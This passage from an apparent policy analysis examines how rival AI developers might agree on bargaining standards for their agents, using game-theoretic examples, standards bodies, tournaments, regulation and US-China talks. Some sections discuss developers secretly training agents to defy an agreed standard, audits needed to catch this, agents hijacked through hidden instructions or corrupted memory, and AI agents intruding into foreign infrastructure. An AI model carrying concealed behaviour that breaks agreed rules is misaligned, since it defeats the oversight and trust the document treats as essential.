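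Any procedure that always ends in one of these two standards gives expected payoffs on the line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Moving along that line makes one developer better off and the other worse off, so the developers would disagree about the procedure just as they disagreed about the standard. Adding a procedure for choosing procedures doesn't reduce the disagreement. Torges describes this regress.

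Developers could still reach an agreement, even though the regress rules out a procedure that favours nobody. Failing to agree is equally harmful at every level, and people with opposed interests do accept procedures such as drawing lots. Torges cites political scientist Oran Young's suggestion that negotiators can settle on a solution because it stands out. For example, an even coin toss stands out more than one weighted three to one, though neither is neutral.

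Torges acknowledges that capable agents might also resolve a disagreement over bargaining solutions through reasoning. They would only need to find axioms reasonable enough for both to feel comfortable with the result, not a uniquely rational rule. But training may already have fixed their preferences among bargaining solutions, and a capable agent can work out before the discussion starts which axioms favour it.

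### Agreeing before anyone knows who gains

Torges argues that developers are better placed to agree on a standard than their agents will be, because developers know less. They are unsure what they will want, which selection rules would suit them and how any given standard would affect them, but they are much surer that a catastrophic conflict would be bad. The choice therefore looks more like a pure coordination game, which they can often solve just by talking. Torges also expects human psychology to help, since people tend to care more about avoiding losses than about winning the largest possible share. Negotiators who can't tell which deals are Pareto-optimal also have less reason to hold out for a particular one, although they may settle for a deal that misses possible gains.

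The contract game offers a way to test the argument from ignorance. Suppose the developers must choose a standard before they know whose agents will have the better role. Developer 1 will have it with probability q, and Developer 2 otherwise. A utilitarian standard gives 4 to the developer with the better role and 1 to the other, so their expected payoffs are

Developer 1: 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Developer 2: q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q.

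In an illustrative game, not based on data about real developers, an egalitarian standard gives each of two developers 2. Developer 1 prefers the utilitarian standard if q is above 1/3, and Developer 2 prefers it if q is below 2/3, so both prefer it only when q is between 1/3 and 2/3. At q = 1/2, each expects 2.5 under the utilitarian standard. At q = 0.8, Developer 1 expects 3.4 and Developer 2 expects 1.6, so Developer 2 would rather have the egalitarian standard. Nash's rule doesn't widen the range of q over which they agree, because it lies halfway between the other two standards and each developer ranks it second whenever they disagree.

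In this illustration, a little information can end the agreement. If the odds start out even, one report on who will have the better role moves q to 0.7 if such reports are right 70% of the time. Two independent reports that agree, each right 60% of the time, move it to about 0.69. Developers who want to rely on not knowing their future positions would therefore have to agree before they have even moderately reliable evidence about them. A developer with far more computing power or customers than its rival may already have such evidence.

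The developers may also estimate the odds differently. If each is 90% sure that it will have the better role, both choose the utilitarian standard. If each is 80% sure that the other will have it, both choose the egalitarian one. They disagree only when they hold similar views about who has the advantage. Joint overconfidence helps the developers agree here, though one will be disappointed, whereas it led to a fight in the dispute over a prize.

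The timing of an agreement matters less if the better role keeps switching between the developers. In that case, q represents the share of deals in which Developer 1 has that role. If that share is close to a half, both developers prefer the utilitarian standard even after they know exactly what each deal will look like. Early agreement is most useful when one developer will have a lasting advantage but nobody yet knows which one.

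Standard-setting in other industries gives Torges some support. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) review how companies agree on compatibility standards, the design rules that let different companies' products work together. They cite Simcoe's finding that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, took longer to reach agreement as the internet became a commercial platform. They also describe a drawback of starting early, which is that standards then depend heavily on universities and government laboratories because companies have little incentive to contribute technology before they see a commercial opportunity.

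*Co-opetition and Prelaunch in Standard Setting for Developing Technologies* finds that companies can profit from committing to a technology before it is fully developed, as they did with the compact disc. But sponsors of a common format have to share the profits, and a developer that expects to lead the market may prefer to wait.

### Moving together, moving first and holding out

If the developers don't agree early, the outcome depends on the order in which they act. Torges distinguishes three cases.

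In a close race, each developer must choose its agent's design before seeing the other's. This is the contract game with simultaneous moves, and the two designs may or may not match.

If one developer is clearly ahead, it moves first and the other does best by following. The developers get payoffs of 4 and 1 if Developer 1 moves first, and 2 each if Developer 2 does. Torges considers coordination close to guaranteed only when one developer has a clear lead, but a developer that far ahead may hardly need to bargain.

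The advantage of moving first can cause a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. Moving first instead of second is worth 2 to Developer 1 and 1 to Developer 2. Suppose a developer can move faster by skipping tests, and each month of skipped testing lowers its payoff by 0.5 because of later failures. Developer 2 would skip up to two months to be first, and Developer 1 would skip up to four. Developer 1 can therefore move first by skipping slightly more than two months, which reduces its payoff from 4 to about 3. The outcome is worse if both commit before either can verify what the other has done, because they are then playing the simultaneous game again, but neither can back down.

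Most commitments can be broken, and how firm they are can depend on what the other side demands. Suppose Developer 2 has publicly promised to accept nothing worse than Draft S and would lose 1.2 in reputation if it broke its word. Accepting a demand for Draft B would leave it with 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it does better to refuse and get nothing. Accepting a demand for a coin toss would leave it with 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so it gives in. Developer 1 therefore gets 3 if it demands the coin toss and nothing if it demands Draft B.

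In Torges's remaining case, the developers release one version after another and can change their standard each time. They can therefore correct a mismatch, but they also have a reason to hold out. Suppose Developer 1's agents insist on Draft B. Developer 2 could accept 1 per release, or refuse for one release in the hope of getting 2 from then on. If ten more releases will follow, Developer 2 loses 1 now by refusing and could gain 10 later, so refusing is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 10%. The same threshold applies to Developer 1, which would risk 2 to gain 20. Fearon (1998) makes the same point about states in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, arguing that the prospect of a long future together makes an agreement easier to enforce but also makes each side bargain harder over the terms.

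Developers could also arrive at a standard without planning it, through repeated interactions between their systems. Torges describes two developers whose early systems interact badly for reasons that neither understands. Each adjusts its later releases until the systems work well together, and more powerful successors inherit the compatibility. This process requires slow and continuous progress, so that the developers learn from small failures before they risk large ones.

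### Committees, market leaders and hybrids

Economists have studied the same choices in how companies set technical standards. Farrell and Simcoe distinguish between the benefit every company gets from compatibility and the extra benefit a company gets when its own technology becomes the standard. If the extra benefit is close to zero, almost any way of choosing a standard works well. As it grows, companies push harder for their own design. In these terms, Torges claims that ignorance makes the extra benefit small.

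The usual model of standard-setting comes from Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988). They compare a committee, where companies negotiate before making any irreversible choice, with a market, where they make such choices without talking and coordinate only if one moves first and the others follow. Farrell and Simcoe describe the committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. They compare the market to a game in which two players can each grab a dollar, but both lose if they grab at once.

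Farrell and Saloner find that companies coordinate more often through the committee but take longer, and that the committee does better overall even accounting for the delay. They also find that a hybrid, in which companies negotiate but can still move on their own, does better than the committee.

A simplified version of their model can use the symmetric contract game, where a common standard is worth 3 to the developer that prefers it and 2 to the other. Each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 10%. In the committee, each developer insists or concedes in every round, and they agree once exactly one of them concedes. In the market, each developer adopts its own standard or waits. If only one adopts, the other follows, but if both adopt in the same round, they are permanently incompatible and get nothing. In the hybrid, each round starts with a committee meeting, and if it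 fails, the developers can adopt their own standards or wait. The table gives the results when both developers use the same equilibrium strategy.

| | Chance of a common standard | Average number of rounds | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 74% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Committee | 100% | 3.7 | 1.96 |
| Hybrid | 83% | 1.5 | 1.99 |

The hybrid is faster than the committee because either developer can end a deadlock by adopting its own standard. All three methods are disappointing, however, because the struggle over whose standard wins uses up everything a developer could gain by winning. Each developer could have had 2 by letting the other choose, or an expected 2.5 if they had tossed a coin at the start.

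The ranking changes when incompatibility is dangerous. If two incompatible standards led to a conflict with a loss of 100 for each developer, both developers in the market would hesitate to adopt a standard first. They would take about 20 rounds on average, still end up incompatible 1.3% of the time, and have an expected payoff of only 0.41 each. The committee's result wouldn't change, because it never ends in incompatible standards. The hybrid would still do better than the committee, but by only about 0.001. For the most dangerous conflicts, developers would therefore have little reason to keep the option of adopting a standard alone, provided that nothing terrible happens while they negotiate.

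Delaney and Driouchi (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, challenge the idea that either committees or market competition are generally the better way to set a standard. In their model, the value of a standard changes unpredictably over time, and a company can't recover the cost of adopting it. A company should negotiate until it expects more from leading than from following, then adopt its own standard. They find that the two methods have equal equilibrium payoffs. A company that holds out in a committee is as well off as if it conceded, while in the market, rivals compete to move first until leading is worth no more than following.

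This equality compares companies that are negotiating with the same companies later, when one of them is ready to move alone, so it doesn't show that a developer in a given situation would do equally well with either method. The model's account of timing is more useful for AI standards. As long as the value of a standard is very uncertain, companies are willing to negotiate but prefer to delay adoption. Torges's ignorant developers might therefore find it easy to agree in principle and still put off building the standard into their agents. Coordination is least likely when both companies have a lot to gain from moving first.

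When there are more than two developers, they also have to decide who takes part. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, argues that an industry-wide group is more likely to produce a single standard, while smaller competing groups tend to decide faster. But if six developers split into two groups of three and the groups choose incompatible rules, nine of the 15 pairs of developers have no common standard. Rival groups can still merge their designs, as they did for the DVD, though disagreements over the specification delayed its introduction.

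Technical standard-setters have two other ways around a deadlock. One is to build a converter, like software that reads several file formats, so that each side can keep its own system. This wouldn't help in the contract game, because the two companies have to sign the same draft whatever format their agents use. The other is to standardise only what everyone can accept. Van Wegberg notes that an early partial standard can stop companies from committing to incompatible technologies, though it leaves some incompatibility in place. Developers could similarly agree on a shared random signal and a renegotiation routine while they continue to argue about the selection rule.

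A deadlock can also have some value. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, vested interests turn the search for consensus into a war of attrition, and the delay helps to select better technology because the sponsor of a good design will hold out longer. They find that the process often works even better if an influential third party can listen to the discussion and then decide. The argument for delay is weaker for selection rules, because a developer that holds out for the utilitarian rule, for example, reveals how much it expects to gain from the rule, which has little to do with whether the rule is fair.

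### When an agreement enforces itself

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that coordination problems between states differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma in important ways. Drawing on this work, Torges expects developers to need little policing once they have agreed on a standard. Even a developer that wanted the other standard has no reason to leave the agreed one while the others keep to it.

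This holds only if the other side doesn't give in to the departure. Suppose the standard tells both agents to follow a coin toss, but Developer 1 secretly trains its agent to keep demanding Draft B when the coin selects Draft S. Developer 1 then gets 4 instead of 2 if Agent 2 gives in, and nothing if Agent 2 refuses. On average, Developer 1 gains from the tougher agent if Agent 2 gives in more than half the time. Developer 2 could gain from the same trick under the same condition.

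A standard could prevent this by requiring agents never to give in. But an agent may refuse Draft S because it misread the signal or because its customer set a real constraint. A rule against giving in would then block a deal that both sides wanted. The developers therefore have to decide how often an agent may give in. If the limit is less than half the time, secret toughness brings no advantage in this game. The exact limit would depend on the payoffs, which differ from deal to deal.

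Secrecy protects a developer that cheats, because a rival that knew about the tougher agent could make its own agent firmer. But a developer can also gain by breaching the standard openly. If Developer 1 announces before its rival's release that its agents will sign only Draft B, and makes this impossible to reverse, Developer 2 does best to follow. Developer 1 then gets 4, compared with 3 under the coin toss. Transparency makes it harder to cheat in secret, but it also makes such announcements more credible. The standard is safer if the developers can't change their agents shortly before release without the others' consent, or if several of them would refuse to accommodate a developer that tried to impose its own terms. By refusing, Developer 2 gives up the 1 it would get by following, so it would need to expect its firmness to benefit it in later deals.

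### A mediator for the design of agents

The developers could also ask a third party to change their incentives. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of an agent as a game in its own right, as Clifton does, and ask how a mediator could improve the result. Their term "mediator" covers anything that restricts the available designs, pays for certain choices, recommends choices or controls what the players know.

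In the first example, two parties negotiate a contract through agents. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the deal more efficient but also strengthens the second party's bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. Both would have done better with expensive models and no tool, getting 3.91 and 4.23.

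If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, and the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party gets slightly less than before. It would have reason to oppose the ban unless the first party compensated it, which the first party could easily do out of its own gain. A mediator that only raises the total may not produce a standard that every developer would accept.

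Their example of two parties choosing a communication format for their agents is closer to the contract game. One party prefers ordinary language and the other a structured format. If they choose the same format, the party that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any party that uses ordinary language while the other uses the structured format. Ordinary language is then each party's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

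The same method works in the contract game. If a mediator promises each developer slightly more than 2 whenever its agent signs Draft B and the other signs Draft S, both agents sign Draft B, provided the developers believe that the mediator could and would pay. Promises for Draft S would work as well, so somebody has to decide which set the mediator makes. Developers who can't agree on a standard may be unable to agree on a mediator's instructions for the same reason. Madmon and Tennenholtz also describe a mediator that recommends each format half the time. Both parties then expect 4, and neither gains by ignoring a recommendation. This works like the shared coin toss and is easy to accept in their example because the game is symmetric.

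One test of mediation uses data from bargaining between language models. Two parties each choose one of 13 models to negotiate for them, and the payoffs are averages over many bargaining situations. The only equilibrium without mediation pairs two versions of Claude and gives the parties a total payoff of about 0.073. If a platform lets them choose only among Google's Gemini models, except one older version, the total rises by about 11%. If the platform instead recommends pairs of models and rewards parties when both follow the recommendation, the total rises by about 30%, and the rewards amount to about a tenth of the original total.

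The restriction had to be chosen carefully. Including the older Gemini model allows another equilibrium in which the parties do worse than with no restriction. The models are also several generations old. More fundamentally, the players in this test are customers choosing among finished models on someone else's platform. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly accept a mediator that improved bargaining by excluding their products. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can harm the companies whose designs it discourages, and suggest treating those companies as players too or requiring that nobody end up worse off. They also accept that some markets correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can make matters worse.

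### One system instead of several

Developers could avoid the need for a standard by building a single system together. Torges thinks this would be better for humanity, because a joint system leaves no separate AI systems to bargain with each other. He also thinks a joint project would reduce the pressure to race and would be harder for developers to abandon than a set of compatible features.

The developers would still have to bargain over what the system should do and who should own it, but they could do this once, before building it, and agree on how to divide the proceeds separately from what the system decides. In the contract game, a joint system would always sign Draft B for a total of 5. If the payoffs are in money, the developers could split this 3.25 to 1.75, which is better for both than the 3 and 1.5 they would expect from a coin toss. Developers who kept separate systems could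 get the same result by paying each other after each deal, but they would have to verify more.

To predict whether developers would choose a shared standard or a joint project, Torges compares how hard it would be to find partners, negotiate terms, and govern or enforce each agreement. There are few leading developers and they know each other, so finding partners would be easy either way. He can't say which agreement would be harder to negotiate, since technical standards are complicated and so are the institutions that a joint project needs. He expects the largest difference in governance and enforcement. A standard would need little enforcement if following it were in each developer's interest, while a joint project would have to merge teams that used to compete. Each additional developer would also add much more difficulty to a joint project than to a standard.

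Torges therefore leans towards thinking that developers would choose compatible systems. He knows of no case in which organisations merged or built one system instead of several just to solve a coordination problem. States have built things together for other reasons. European countries shared the cost of the particle physics laboratory CERN because none could afford its facilities alone, and Britain joined the American atomic bomb project because it lacked the capacity to build its own bomb. AI developers might likewise join forces to pool money or talent, and avoid conflict between their systems as a side effect. Rival national projects would be much more reluctant to do so, and competition law could stop private companies from merging.

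The weakest part of this comparison is the estimate that enforcement costs are low. If developers can gain by secretly training tougher agents, a standard needs audits of every new release, and the cost of auditing rises with the number of developers and updates. In the contract game, a joint system produces 0.5 more than two agents that follow a coin toss, so it is the better choice if the cost of running it exceeds the cost of policing the standard by less than 0.5. If each side would lose 100 from a failure, a 1% higher risk of failure under the standard would add another 2 to the joint system's advantage.

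## Institutions through which rivals could agree

Developers who prefer a common standard to a joint system need a forum for negotiating the standard and an organization to maintain it as their agents change. Torges suggests using or improving existing forums, such as the standards bodies IEEE and ISO or the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. Developers might also converge on a standard without negotiating, by adapting their agents to the same test, tournament or popular product.

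### Standards bodies

A formal standards body could publish bargaining rules as it does rules for message formats. Engineers from the companies would draft the text in a committee, the body's members would approve it, and each developer would decide whether to comply. Pressure to comply would come mostly from customers, since a bank or government department could refuse to buy agents that didn't meet the standard.

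The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agents in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency brings companies together and publishes voluntary guidelines, helps to remove barriers between open agent protocols, and researches how agents can prove their identity and interact securely. A bargaining standard would need some of this work, because a contract is of little use if the agent that signed it had no authority to do so. But NIST's description mentions neither bargaining nor how agents should choose among deals. The programme could cover these if NIST read its aims broadly, since one could argue that two agents that sign different drafts of a contract aren't usefully interoperable.

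The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that institutions that take part early may help shape these standards before the standards influence government purchasing and supervision. That influence gives developers a reason both to follow a standard and to fight over its content. If the government bought only agents that followed the utilitarian rule, a company that usually had Agent 1's role in the contract game would gain at its partners' expense on every deal.

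The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects, hosts the Agent2Agent and Model Context protocols. Developers adopt these because their agents can then reach more partners and tools. Volunteers could write a bargaining extension for such a protocol without waiting for governments to vote, but a developer that disliked the extension could leave it out.

The members of ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, are national standards bodies, so a company has to persuade its country's delegation. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence has a remit broad enough to include bargaining if members proposed it. The IEEE, an association of engineers, took over FIPA and its standards for messages between agents in 2005. Bargaining standards would therefore fit the existing purposes of all three organisations, although that isn't evidence that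 anyone is working on them.

### An industry association

Developers could reach an agreement faster in a smaller group. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023. Its member companies pay for it and sit on its board, so the developers who had to apply a standard written there would have agreed to it from the start.

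The Frontier Model Forum's mission includes supporting the development of safety and security standards (*Our mission*), but the Forum focuses mainly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It has workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, AI security and safety frameworks, but none on how agents deal with one another. As of September 2026, its *Publications* page lists no title on bargaining. A catastrophic conflict between AI agents would threaten public safety, so the Forum's mandate arguably covers it, but the Forum has not made such conflict a priority.

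The Frontier Model Forum works on agents as a security problem. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is mostly about attackers who hijack an agent through hidden instructions, corrupt its memory or compromise its tools. It recommends giving agents no more access than they need and asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. These precautions could stop an agent from signing a terrible contract, but they wouldn't help two well-protected agents choose between Draft B and Draft S.

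Bargaining could enter this work in two places. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) asks NIST to support research and guidance on interactions between agents, although again in the context of security. The Forum's brief on security practices also calls for standard tests of how reliably agents perform sensitive tasks even when nobody is attacking them, and negotiating with a rival developer's agent would be such a task.

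Rival companies already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each member benefits from the others' warnings, and none has to accept a smaller share of profits. The same members would find a selection rule harder to accept because it determines who gets more.

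Any standard the Forum adopted would also have limited reach. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. Companies that build negotiating agents on another company's model might not qualify for membership, even though their instructions to those agents could override what the members had agreed.

### What rivals agreed to in 2026

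In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California the same month, and both companies demanded binding federal oversight. Their similar requests to government suggest that the rivals would have some common ground in negotiating an agreement, though the requests aren't an agreement themselves.

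The White House then brought together a larger group. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

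The companies have followed up on the accord since signing it, though so far only by setting deadlines. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have the board committees meet by then.

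These agreements are about oversight, and a company can carry them out alone. One company's auditor can check its models every month and another's every quarter without making either company's models work worse. Two developers could meet every commitment in the accord and still release agents that sign different drafts.

Under an agreement to slow AI development, each company might want the others to slow down while it carried on, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the companies would need a way to detect cheating. The developers in the contract game have less reason to cheat but disagree about which arrangement to adopt. A successful slowdown would show that rivals can monitor one another, which would help to enforce a bargaining standard, but not that they can agree on a selection rule.

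The accord may also have been unusually easy to sign. AI Central argues that the signatories already had all four measures in place and had publicly demanded much more. If so, the companies mainly agreed to continue what they were doing. They have no comparable shared practice for bargaining.

The most useful part of the accord for a bargaining standard is the developers' promise to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Still, the developers could use them to discuss a bargaining standard, and the auditors they hire could later check whether agents follow it. Officials could add the standard to the agenda through the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy. The group is due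 to report on AI's risks and opportunities in about February 2027.

A government can get rivals to negotiate, and the prospect of legislation gives them a reason to keep their promises. The accord mentions that its steps might later become law. But the government also decides who is invited. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy of rules discussed at an August White House meeting with the industry's largest companies. Secrecy would be especially damaging for a bargaining standard, because excluded companies can't make their agents compatible with rules they haven't seen.

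### Tournaments and shared training

Researchers can start a tournament without the developers' permission. Models from competing companies have already played one another in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. A university or a government institute could repeat such matches for each new generation of models and publish the results. Developers would have a reason to respond if customers preferred agents that reliably closed deals.

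The scoring would largely determine what developers learned from the results. Suppose a tournament uses the contract game and each agent plays both roles equally often. Tough agents always insist on their favourite draft. Flexible agents give in to tough ones and toss a coin with one another. An agent's average payoff is then:

| | Against a tough agent | Against a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough agent** | 0 | 3 |
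| **Flexible agent** | 1.5 | 2.25 |

If the organisers rank agents by their own payoffs, tough agents outscore flexible ones as long as they make up less than a third of a large field. Developers who want to win will therefore keep entering tough agents until a third of the field is tough. Every agent then earns an average payoff of 2, compared with 2.25 if all were flexible, and one match in nine ends without a deal.

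Ranking agents by how often they reach a deal removes this incentive but favours agents that accept any offer, which developers wouldn't want to release. The organisers could instead publish one score for how often an agent fails to reach a deal with reasonable partners and another for how much it concedes to a partner that pushes. If a developer improved the first score by making its agent too willing to concede, the second would show it.

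Shared training would go further than a tournament, because the agents could adjust to one another before release. The companies would have to connect unfinished models and let them negotiate many thousands of times, and each would worry about what its rivals could learn from its model. One concern is adversarial distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on it in February 2026. A neutral host could keep the transcripts private and return only the training signal, but an agent that learns from its partner's behaviour necessarily gains some information about that partner.

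Joint training also has to continue after the first release, because an agent that one company retrains alone may lose the behavior that made it compatible with the others. Torges's proposal would therefore work best as an ongoing service that developers could use whenever they changed a model, though this would cost more than a one-off tournament.

### Required tests against deployed agents

A regulator could instead require each new agent, before its release, to negotiate with agents already in use. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before they are released to the public. Officials could add negotiations to these examinations, but a developer that expected to fail could decline to take part unless the scheme became compulsory.

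The number of tests would be manageable if only a few developers took part. If six developers each released four models a year, testing each of the 24 against the other five developers' current models would take 120 pairings a year. That would rise to 360 if each developer kept three versions in service. Choosing test disputes that show whether the agents would agree in a crisis would be harder.

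Torges warns about a race to release first, which is most likely if a failed test blocks only the newcomer. The company whose agent is already in use then loses nothing by refusing to adapt, so the newcomer has to accept that company's terms. Over thousands of deals, this advantage could be large enough for companies to cut safety checks in order to release first.

Making both companies responsible for a failure wouldn't necessarily help. If a mismatch suspended the older agent too, a small developer could enter a stubborn agent and threaten to shut down a rival's entire business. The regulator would have to judge which side was being unreasonable, and for that it would need some view of what a reasonable demand was.

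Testing every agent against the same reference agent would remove the reward for releasing first. If the reference agent always followed the coin toss, both developers would have to prepare for the toss, regardless of who released first. But whoever programmed the reference agent would in effect choose the selection rule. Developers could therefore use the test to enforce an agreement on the rule, but they would still need to reach one.

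The regulator could avoid much of this dispute with a less ambitious test, requiring only that agents fall back on a safe outcome, such as the guaranteed minimum of (2, 1), when they fail to agree. A newcomer could then pass without accepting the older agent's favourite draft. The older agent would need a compatible fallback too, so the requirement would have to apply to agents already in use. If the fallback encouraged developers to make their agents more demanding, the regulator would also have to check whether they had done so.

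### A bargaining service

A third party could also run Torges's bargaining module as a service. Each agent would send its information to the service and receive a settlement.

The service would be most useful once many agents used it. Suppose agents that negotiate without it end up in the contract game's third equilibrium, in which they often sign different drafts. Each developer then gets an average of 1 across both roles. If both sides use the service, it tosses a coin for them and each averages 2.25, a gain of 1.25. If installing and running the service costs 0.25 per negotiation whether or not the partner uses it, joining is worthwhile only when more than 20% of partners are users. The first few customers would lose money unless somebody subsidised them or one large company brought its own partners along.

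Once every developer had joined, the provider could raise the cost to almost 1.25 before any of them would do better by leaving. It could also change the selection rule to favour its largest customers. An open-source module would prevent the price increase, since nobody could charge for access, but developers would still have to agree on who could change the code. A service owned by one of the developers would be even harder for rivals to trust with their private information.

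### Focal points, linked issues and experts

In all of these settings, somebody has to propose a particular arrangement. Torges suggests that researchers identify solutions that stand out, known as focal points, and that people concerned with AI safety promote them. This could work because discussion can make an arrangement prominent.

But the contract game has several prominent solutions. Draft S, with its equal payoffs, stands out as much as the coin toss, and a company that cares about total value could say the same of Draft B. If different groups of experts promoted different solutions, each developer would cite the group whose solution favoured it. Researchers who want a focal point would probably do better to agree on one before approaching the companies, or to start with details that favour nobody, such as which signal counts as heads.

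Institutions can also help developers trade concessions on separate issues, which political scientists call issue linkage. Moving from Draft S to Draft B lowers Developer 2's payoff by 1 and raises Developer 1's by 2. Suppose the developers must also choose a message format, and Developer 2's format would raise its own payoff by 1.5 and lower Developer 1's by 0.5. Either change alone would leave one developer worse off, but adopting both would raise Developer 1's payoff by 1.5 and Developer 2's by 0.5.

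This makes issue linkage the most promising of Torges's suggestions for the disagreement over selection rules. Developers meet repeatedly on security, testing and protocols, so they have things to exchange. But a dispute over one part of a linked deal can make the whole deal fail. If the companies tie a bargaining standard to an agreement on message formats, a quarrel over formats could delay a standard they were otherwise ready to adopt.

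Expert communities have helped governments reach agreements by explaining how a danger could arise and what would prevent it. Torges recommends the same approach here, including benchmarks that show machine-learning researchers what happens when developers don't coordinate. Experts are well placed to settle technical questions, such as how to measure a mismatch or whether two agents use the same random signal, but they have less authority over whether a company should accept a payoff of 1 so that another can have 4.

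Better information could undermine one of Torges's reasons for optimism. He thinks developers can agree partly because they don't know who would gain from a standard. They would find out if a benchmark published each company's payoffs. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing how often pairs of agents failed to agree, and how much both sides lost, without revealing which company's agent did better when they did agree. But the companies could still run the same experiments privately, so this would only delay their finding out.

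### When the developers are in rival states

Most of these routes depend on developers answering to the same government, or to governments that trust each other. A Chinese developer that doesn't sell to American agencies has little reason to comply with an American purchasing rule. Neither country would readily let the other's auditors examine its most capable systems. The two governments might also be principals themselves, using military or diplomatic agents that no company could instruct to follow a commercial standard.

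A standards programme with a national purpose could make agreement between rivals harder. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that one of the initiative's aims is American leadership in international standards bodies, and NIST also speaks of cementing American dominance in the technology. American companies may find this attractive, but a Chinese delegation could reasonably suspect that a bargaining rule developed under the initiative would favour American agents. Both countries would be more likely to accept a rule they had helped to write.

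In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House planned a meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command.

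Bessent also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings "between our systems", according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language article from the news agency Report. That purpose would be close to a bargaining standard if he meant AI systems, but he may have meant political systems. The practical measures in the article are notification of serious incidents and exchanges about testing, and it mentions no rule for how American and Chinese agents should bargain.

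Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Even if that report is right, "guardrails" could mean many things, and a promise to keep people in control wouldn't determine what those people instruct their agents to accept.

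Issue linkage looks less promising between these governments than between companies. The week of the summit, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China objected. The leaders still discussed AI safety, but there is no sign that either side traded a concession on chips for one on AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that the countries may start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. This is closer to Torges's other suggestion, that rivals who have reached agreements on unrelated matters will find later ones easier. Building trust this way may take years to help with something as sensitive as military agents.

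Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel is a more modest goal that addresses a real cause of conflict. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a case in which one country's AI agents get into the other's sensitive infrastructure. The first country would then need to convince the second that it hadn't ordered an attack.

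A telephone call alone might not do this. Suppose the second country thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. If an attacker would also call and claim it was an accident, the call should leave the estimate at 30%. Now suppose the first country provides convincing records of its agents' instructions. If an innocent country could produce such records 80% of the time and an attacker could forge them 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 10%.

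The channel would therefore be more useful if the two governments agreed in advance on what counts as an incident, which records to keep and how to check them. They could do this without deciding how their agents should divide anything. The channel would also have to work quickly enough for people to intervene, because agents that negotiate and retaliate within seconds could finish a conflict before anyone made a call.

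## Competition law and the interests of third parties

Most of the options open to companies require rivals to agree on how their products behave. Such agreements are suspect under competition law (antitrust law in the US) because rivals can use them to gain at their customers' expense. An agreement on message formats rarely raises this problem, since two sellers whose agents use the same protocol can still set their own prices. But if their agents also share a rule for dividing the gains from a sale, that rule helps set the price.

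### When a shared rule fixes the price

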